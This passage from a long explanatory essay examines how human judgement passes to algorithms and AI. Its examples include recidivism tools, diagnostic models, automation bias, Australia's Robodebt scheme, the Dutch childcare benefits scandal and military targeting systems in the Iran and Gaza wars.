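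Not every commercial tool performs as well as the researchers' model. COMPAS, which American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task, according to *Psychological AI*. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment in which laypeople had matched an algorithm at predicting reoffending, and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, especially when participants did not learn immediately whether each answer was correct. Judges seldom get such quick feedback, so the original experiment probably made human judgement look better than it is.

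### Doctors, language models and both together

Early formulas needed someone to turn each case into numbers, but a language model can read the notes. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into a diagnostic exercise. A doctor or AI system started with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests at a price and named the disease. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 20 per cent for the 21 doctors, and spent less on tests than they did.

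The doctors could not look anything up or consult a specialist, as they would with a baffling patient. The cases were also deliberately unusual, so the result does not show how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests. Still, a gap of 60 percentage points is hard to explain by a lack of reference material, and o3 is now an old model.

Many people hope to avoid choosing between doctors and machines by having them decide together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a fairly large effect) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23).

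The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. In recognising birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people were 81 per cent accurate and the combination 90 per cent.

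Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the machine. This fits the broken-leg argument, since the people judging hotel reviews presumably overruled the AI too often when it was right. But the explanation remains a hypothesis because, as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out, comparing averages cannot explain why a partnership works.

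Newer AI has not changed the pattern. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), published in *AutoAnalysis* in October, covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked small samples of their work. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes included a score for AI alone, and in these, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI alone also beat people alone on decision tasks, in which participants choose from a fixed set of options. Because the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, it probably understates what current models can do.

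The results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or office. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. Even so, the finding suggests that asking a doctor to check every diagnosis may be a worse use of her time than giving her the work she does better than the machine.

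### Who chooses the outcome?

All these comparisons need an agreed outcome to score against, such as a missed court date or a confirmed diagnosis. Recht calls the consequence "metrical determinism", meaning that once people settle how to score decisions, they have in effect settled which procedure is best. Comparing the scores cannot show who should have chosen the scoring method.

Dawes describes a case in which people had to make that choice. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping an armed suspect, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers named three criteria, which were stopping power, a low risk of serious injury and a low risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. Since the policymakers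 could not agree on how to weight the criteria, the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping people and less likely to injure them, and everyone involved accepted it.

Calculation helped here because it separated what the bullets do from what the city wanted. But weighting the ratings equally in effect gave harm roughly twice the weight of stopping power, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. This did not affect the comparison with the old bullet, which was worse on every count, but it could matter in choosing among the eight best bullets, where more stopping power came only with more harm. Even a record of accurate predictions could not settle how much additional risk to a bystander Denver should accept to protect a police officer.

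People also chose the bail model's objective. New York's legislators had told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so a defendant who returned counted as a success even if he had lost his job or committed a robbery in the meantime. If the legislators had also told judges to prevent robberies, a model trained for that purpose would have recommended jailing some different people.

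## How does judgement pass to machines while people stay formally in charge?

Judgement can pass to a machine even when people keep the formal power to decide. Legislators can change the objective they set for a bail model, and a judge can ignore the model's recommendation. Most public bodies that use calculating systems keep a similar arrangement, in which a person signs the decision and the law treats that person as having made it. But officials may start to pursue the number a system reports and forget the purpose behind it. They may accept its answers because they trust it, or because they have too many cases to examine any of them properly. After some years they may be unable to tell when it is wrong. If it then causes harm, everyone involved may be able to blame somebody else.

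### A number in place of the aim

Organisations can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they measure something close to it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart pointed out that a long-reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control what people do, because people respond to the measure. This is now called Goodhart's law. England, for example, told its ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that some services recorded far more response times just under eight minutes than just over. Some had "corrected" their records, which did not help patients.

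Staff who alter a record still know that the point is to reach the patient. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a deeper change, in which people come to want the number itself. Value capture happens when someone whose values are subtle or still forming gets a simplified version of them from an institution or a device, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without any adjustment. Nguyen tells of a couple on holiday in Europe who, though nobody was paying them to walk, would not go to the opera with their friend because it would add too few steps to their fitness trackers.

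Nguyen's best evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, some specialised in research, others in corporate law or in serving poor communities, and applicants had to ask themselves what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to assume they should aim for the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked. Schools that kept an unusual mission dropped in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their distinctive missions. Nguyen notes that the administrators may have kept their old values and only responded to pressure, whereas many students adopted the ranking as their own value.

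Governments can be captured by rankings too. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the warning and worked to improve their positions, although no reward depended on their rank.

Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always bad. Many people buy a fitness tracker because they hope to adopt its goals as their own, and they do walk more. A law school ranking also helps an applicant who has never met a lawyer. He exempts what he calls the controlled use of a proxy, as when someone counts steps for a few months, asks whether she feels healthier and gives up the tracker if she does not. A department can treat its targets the same way if someone with the authority to change them checks from time to time whether they still serve its aim. This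 check is easy to neglect because an official whose values have been captured may sound no different. She may sincerely say that her department exists to support people in need while she judges each week's work by how much money it recovered.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports a tumour because the software wrongly marked one, and an error of omission if she misses a tumour that the software left unmarked.

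Qazi and colleagues (2025) looked for the bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 doctors in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of them, chosen at random, had unaltered advice, and the other half had advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three cases. Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the flawed advice 73.3 per cent. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

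Whether people correct a machine's mistakes depends on effort as well as trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

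A language model may attract more trust than older systems because it explains its output. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible but do not always help the user catch mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the output was much easier than doing the task alone. If a model rejects a benefit claim and cites a line on page three of the file, an official can check that line in seconds. If it cites only the general pattern of the application, she has to study the whole file or accept the decision unchecked.

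These findings may exaggerate what happens at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no sign of it in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own jobs. Several of the nine paid online workers to make judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts doing familiar work did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

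Deferring to an accurate machine is usually better than overruling it, so *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reserves the word "overreliance" for cases in which people rely on a model beyond what its abilities warrant. But users seldom know where those abilities end. Making people decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces overreliance, but they then have to do the whole task themselves, and an office that bought the system to save time will not want that.

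### Ninety seconds a case

An official who has to approve 300 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day can spend 90 seconds on each if she does nothing else. At 250 words a minute, she can read about 375 words in that time, which is less than a page of many case files, and this leaves her no time to think about them. With 600 decisions, she has 45 seconds for each.

She also has little reason to check carefully. If the system is right in 297 of the 300 cases, she has to examine about a hundred files for every error she finds. If her manager counts approvals, taking this care will make her look slow.

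According to ProPublica (2023), doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off denials of payment in batches after a computer had matched each test or treatment against a list of accepted diagnoses. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that it used simple sorting technology, and only after patients had been treated, so nobody went without care. But a patient can still receive a bill that no doctor has considered. A doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds meets a rule that a doctor must decide, but exercises none of the medical judgement that the rule was presumably meant to ensure.

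Time pressure does not always make people defer more to machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, notes that experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results and that its effect may depend on the task. Lack of time is still a problem, because an official cannot use information she had no time to read, however independent-minded she is.

The official with 300 decisions could instead use the same seven and a half hours to examine 15 of them, chosen at random, for half an hour each. Suppose a fault in the system makes 20 per cent of its decisions wrong, and half an hour is enough to recognise it. The probability that the sample contains no wrong decisions is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 per cent, so she will almost certainly discover the fault on the first day. Sampling does nothing for people whose own files stay unopened, and they need a quick way to appeal.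 But an agency that samples its decisions and listens to appeals has more control over its system than one that hurriedly signs every decision. The same calculation applies to armies that let software propose targets, though there is far less opportunity for appeal.

### Losing the skill to check

A person who examines those 15 files must still be able to recognise a mistake. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those they performed without it in the three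 months after.

Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that regular help from the machine had made the doctors less attentive when they worked alone.

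Nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or to go without it, so anything else that changed over the same period could have caused the fall. The clinics' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first three months to 1,382, with and without AI, in the next three, and the doctors may have been more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. A stronger study would give some doctors AI and withhold it from others, then test both groups without it.

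Even if relying on AI does weaken doctors' skills, patients may still gain. In randomised trials, doctors using AI have generally found more adenomas than doctors without it, and a clinic that always has the machine running will rarely need the unaided skill. Few people regret that accountants have become slower at long division, because calculators can be trusted almost completely. But a doctor is there partly to notice what the AI misses. If using it weakens that ability, the clinic still has a human check, but not a very effective one. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode their skills. Hospitals could likewise set aside some examinations for practice without AI, though they would have to tell patients why the machine was off.

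### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department had long compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Where the two differed most, an officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. In an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described how Robodebt changed this process. The tax figure became the main evidence, and people had to go online to disprove it. If they did not reply, or confirmed the figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

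Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
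|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |

While she was out of work, she truthfully declared that she earned nothing and lawfully received 13 × A$500 = A$6,500. Her averaged income would have entitled her to only A$50 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. With the 10 per cent penalty that the scheme could add, the department demands A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but not for people with irregular work, whom the fortnightly rule is meant to help when they have no income.

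The department had good reason to expect that many people would not reply. In its 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent made contact. It wrote to addresses that were sometimes years out of date, and deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. Its website had told people to keep their payslips for six months, but the letters asked about income from up to five years earlier. In September 2016 the scheme grew from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. Officers had previously taken a year to review that many cases, at three hours each, and the plan was to do without them wherever possible. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

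In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would have to change. But the proposal that reached Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

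At the end of 2016 newspapers published many accounts of false debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry, and senior officials gave him a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. He concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted his report against their critics from then on. Members of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals set aside some of the debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department recalculated those debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. It stopped only in November 2019, after two people took their cases to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General advised that an average was not enough to establish a debt.

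The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to Information Age, 526,000 people received debt notices. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some recipients went without food or died by suicide because of the scheme. The new payments are due by the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

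None of this needed artificial intelligence, since a clerk could have done the division on paper. The institutions were at fault for accepting a number as proof, and a more sophisticated calculation would not have fixed that. Human lawyers had already pointed out the conflict between the benefits law and the plan, and officials left their warning out of a Cabinet paper. A language model of late 2026, given the law and the plan, would probably have pointed out the same conflict within minutes, but officials could have left out its warning too.

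The computer still made a difference, because Robodebt made accusations almost free by removing the need to talk to people about their income. An officer who had to phone them would have heard the same innocent explanation again and again, and would have had to decide whether to believe it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that the Dutch tax authorities used to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain mistakes. The authorities trained it on earlier applications that they had labelled correct or incorrect, and it learned which features were associated with the incorrect ones. One feature was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Non-citizens received higher risk scores as a result, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling*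 (2021). Removing that feature might not have solved the problem, because a neutral-looking feature such as a postcode can serve as a proxy for nationality.

The applications with the highest scores went to an official for review, so a person remained formally in charge. But Amnesty found that the official received no explanation of the score. She knew that the system had flagged the parent as a risk, but not why, or what evidence would clear them. She therefore had no reasoning to check, whereas anybody who learned how the averaging in Robodebt worked could see the mistake.

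The consequences were severe because the tax office treated the benefit as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Families lost their homes and marriages broke up. Social workers took more than 1,600 children from parents caught up in the scandal.

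Melissa Heikkilä reported in Politico that a mother named Leysner thought the first demand she received was a simple mistake. The ordeal lasted nine years. She fell into depression, separated from her children's father and sometimes had to send her son to school with a hole in his shoe. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

*Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty's answers to common questions about its report, describes the model as a small but important part of the affair. The tax office was already demanding full repayment years before it introduced the model in 2013. A parliamentary inquiry, summarised on the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* page, concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to the unjust treatment of citizens.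 Parliament had passed a harsh law, the tax office applied it without mercy and the courts upheld it. The model was used to help select who would receive this treatment, and it directed suspicion at people with foreign nationality.

The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still use AI to look for benefit fraud, and that local organisations and journalists have found signs that it flags certain groups disproportionately. In the Netherlands, a commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

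### Who answers for it?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". He thought it unfair to hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible if neither can predict what the machine will do. The Dutch official with an unexplained score was close to that position, but Robodebt's designers were not, because they had chosen the calculation and knew every step of it.

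Holding anyone to account for Robodebt was still very hard. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC referred neither for prosecution because it judged the admissible evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a criminal court cannot hear the key admissions made during the NACC's investigation.

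The watchdog cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who approved the scheme's development as minister and later became prime minister. It found that he failed to notice the misleading advice because of shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Taxpayers are paying the compensation.

Robodebt only partly fits Weizenbaum's warning about lost responsibility, because the people involved avoided responsibility mostly in ways that large organisations used long before they had computers. They withheld legal advice, left a critical opinion in draft and relied on one another's assurances. The system contributed by removing the need for anyone to look at a particular woman's file and decide that she owed A$6,435.

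Defenders of automation can fairly say that a written rule is easier to check than an official's hunch. Tribunal members rejected averaging once they saw how it worked, whereas an official who dislikes single mothers will not write that in the file. In two of its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) sought to open automated decisions to such checks. It said agencies that automate decisions should explain in plain language how the process works, give people a clear path to a review and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also said the government should consider giving some body the power to audit such systems for fairness and bias. These measures would have exposed a rule that divides income by 26, but they would reveal less about a large neural network because nobody can fully trace how it works.

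Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An official with 90 seconds for each case could easily become one, because she is legally the decision-maker even though her managers chose the system and set the number of cases.

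### A prime minister's second opinion

Sometimes people in power consult a machine when no rule or workload requires it. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told *Dagens Industri* that he used AI tools such as ChatGPT "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. *Aftonbladet* accused him of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman answered that no sensitive information went into the tools and that the prime minister used them only for a rough idea.

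Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, went further in a Washington Times opinion piece (2025), writing that Kristersson was "outsourcing at least part of his decision-making process" to an algorithm under corporate control. Nothing Kristersson said supports this. A leader who asks for the opposite view is looking for objections to his own, and he can ignore the reply. Swedes do not vote for his human advisers either, but those advisers can resign in protest and a parliamentary committee can question them. That may be a reason to keep a record of what a prime minister asks a chatbot.

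Kendal's wider worry came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who a few weeks earlier had imagined an AI so capable that an American president could not do better than follow its recommendations. Altman said that following them might be the correct choice each time, but that society would then have handed over a significant part of its decision-making.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes how a habit of consulting machines might grow into dependence. Leaders most want help with problems that are hard to understand, which are also the problems on which they are least able to recognise bad advice. Because they notice few errors, they trust the machine more, see less need for oversight and consult it more often. Other leaders take this growing use as a sign that the machine works. Meanwhile, the people involved get less practice at thinking such problems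 through. If many governments consult similar models, they may all make the same mistake.

Pilditch argues from a chain of plausible steps, not from measurements. When he wrote, he saw no positive evidence that language models reasoned better than people about an uncertain future. Today's models are much stronger, and he accepts that widespread use could do good if they outperformed people and users knew how reliable they were. But feedback on a budget or a treaty is still just as slow, so a prime minister who follows a model's advice on either may leave office before anyone can tell whether the advice was good.

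A prime minister who never rejected a model's advice might be deferring to it rather than consulting it, though he might also accept the advice because it was good. A stronger sign of deference would be that he could not defend a policy in parliament without repeating the model's answers. Kristersson's account of his second opinions suggests neither.

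## What is AI doing to human judgement in war and nuclear crises?

Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and write reports, while officers keep the authority to strike. A commander may have only minutes to spot bad advice from an AI, compared with the days or weeks a prime minister usually has, and the mistake can kill people before anyone notices it. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from anonymous officials, because the governments involved have published very little.

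### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

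Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military planes were already in the air. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), says officials looked into the report only just before the planned operation, found the chatbot's error and called the operation off.

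One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding, and nobody can check it. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

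If CNN's account is right, the analyst accepted a machine's answer without checking it, which is ordinary automation bias. The officers who read the report made a different mistake. Its familiar format normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources, and they wrongly assumed that someone had.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers don't ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident and much harder for them to see the source.

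Defenders of human oversight can count this episode as a success, because people found the error by going back to the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. An officer who had read only the finished report would have had no reason to object, so final human approval is a weak safeguard when the approver sees only what the machine wrote.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, and other reports give as many as 175 dead. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons, not stray missiles, had hit the site.

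It is also fairly clear that the United States fired the missile. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a military finding that an American missile had struck the school because of a "targeting error". As of June, according to Airwars, the US government had not officially admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, according to the Associated Press (2026), but O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

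The role of AI is harder to establish. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose and manage targets. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Military Times, citing the *Washington Post*, says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time.

People briefed on the early findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from old data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied and nobody had updated to show the school. According to a headline in The Decoder, the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. In September Bloomberg described the unpublished internal review. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), the review blamed outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images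 and too much trust in AI.

Other insiders reject the emphasis on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Their view is easier to reconcile with Bloomberg's than the headlines suggest. People failed to update the data, and if they also trusted the software too much, that was a human error too. The remaining dispute is whether someone would have noticed the school without Maven to rely on.

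A log of who looked at the coordinates, when, and with which images would do much to settle this. According to Military Times, the question "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" became central to the inquiries. Nobody has answered it officially. Even a yes would not show whether that person saw a recent photograph or only confirmed that the coordinates matched the old record.

The military had also let its targeting skills decline before it had the software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the programme from which the system grew, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The shortage of skilled people came before the machine and made it more attractive, unlike in the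 Polish clinics, where doctors seemed to lose some skill after the machine arrived.

### Lavender

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender learned from data on known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score.

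According to these officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. Keating, summarising the account, says that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp".

Abraham's sources said that before the army approved Lavender for general use, officers checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. On this account, the army knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and accepted that error rate, even though people wrongly listed could be bombed.

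People also set the limits on civilian deaths. The officers said that, in the early weeks, a strike on a junior militant was allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and that commanders sometimes accepted more than 100 deaths for a senior one. But a limit of 20 deaths per strike allows many more deaths in total when a machine like Lavender supplies thousands of names. Another program reported when a marked man had gone home, so the bombs often killed his family.

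The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify each target and assess the expected harm to civilians. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Part of the disagreement may be about words, since a ranked list can come from a database and still influence whoever reads it. The *Guardian* found a recorded talk from 2023 in which an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described machine-learning tools that rank people by their similarity to known militants. He stressed that people made the decisions. The main factual dispute is how carefully officers checked the names, and no outsider has seen the records that could resolve it. Six sources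 who agree are better evidence than one, but they may have seen only part of the operation.

### Faster strikes

The campaign against Iran averaged one target every 86 seconds, or 1,000 in 24 hours. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of review, because militaries prepare many targets in advance and teams work in parallel. If 50 people had each spent 12 hours reviewing the list, for example, they would have averaged 36 minutes per target. The number of reviewers and the hours they worked are not public. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time available for review is "exceedingly small".

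Speed also multiplies mistakes, even when the system becomes more accurate:

wrong strikes = number of strikes × share that are wrong

If an air force strikes 250 targets a day and 2 per cent are wrong, it makes 5 wrong strikes a day. If new software halves the error rate to 1 per cent but raises the number of strikes to 1,000 a day, the air force makes 10 wrong strikes. The software's supplier could truthfully advertise fewer errors per strike even though twice as many strikes a day hit the wrong target.

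Robin Geiss, the director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, warned on 20 October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war. His reasons, reported in *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (Global Issues, 2026), were that AI shortens the time between finding a target and striking it, and lets forces attack far more targets a day. Many of the systems are also opaque, which in his view raises the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation. A month earlier, witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington had warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

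These are warnings rather than measurements, and faster analysis need not mean less deliberation. If a commander must decide within 30 minutes and her staff need 25 to assemble the facts, she has 5 minutes left to think. Software that does their work in 5 minutes leaves her 25. Her superiors determine whether she gets to think for that long, and they may prefer to use the extra time for more strikes. In the Iran war, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, praised AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

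Feldstein also complains, more broadly, that commanders came to treat the pace and scale of strikes as if they were victory. The coalition reached 13,000 targets within a month. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. Law schools did something similar when they pursued their ranking. Commanders can easily report a count of targets every morning, but they have no comparable number for whether the other side is closer to accepting terms. It would be unfair to blame AI for much of this, because American commanders in Vietnam relied on counts of enemy dead without machine learning.

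### Could better information spare civilians?

The case for military AI starts with the mistakes people have made without it. In July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing. Better use of the system would have saved the passengers.

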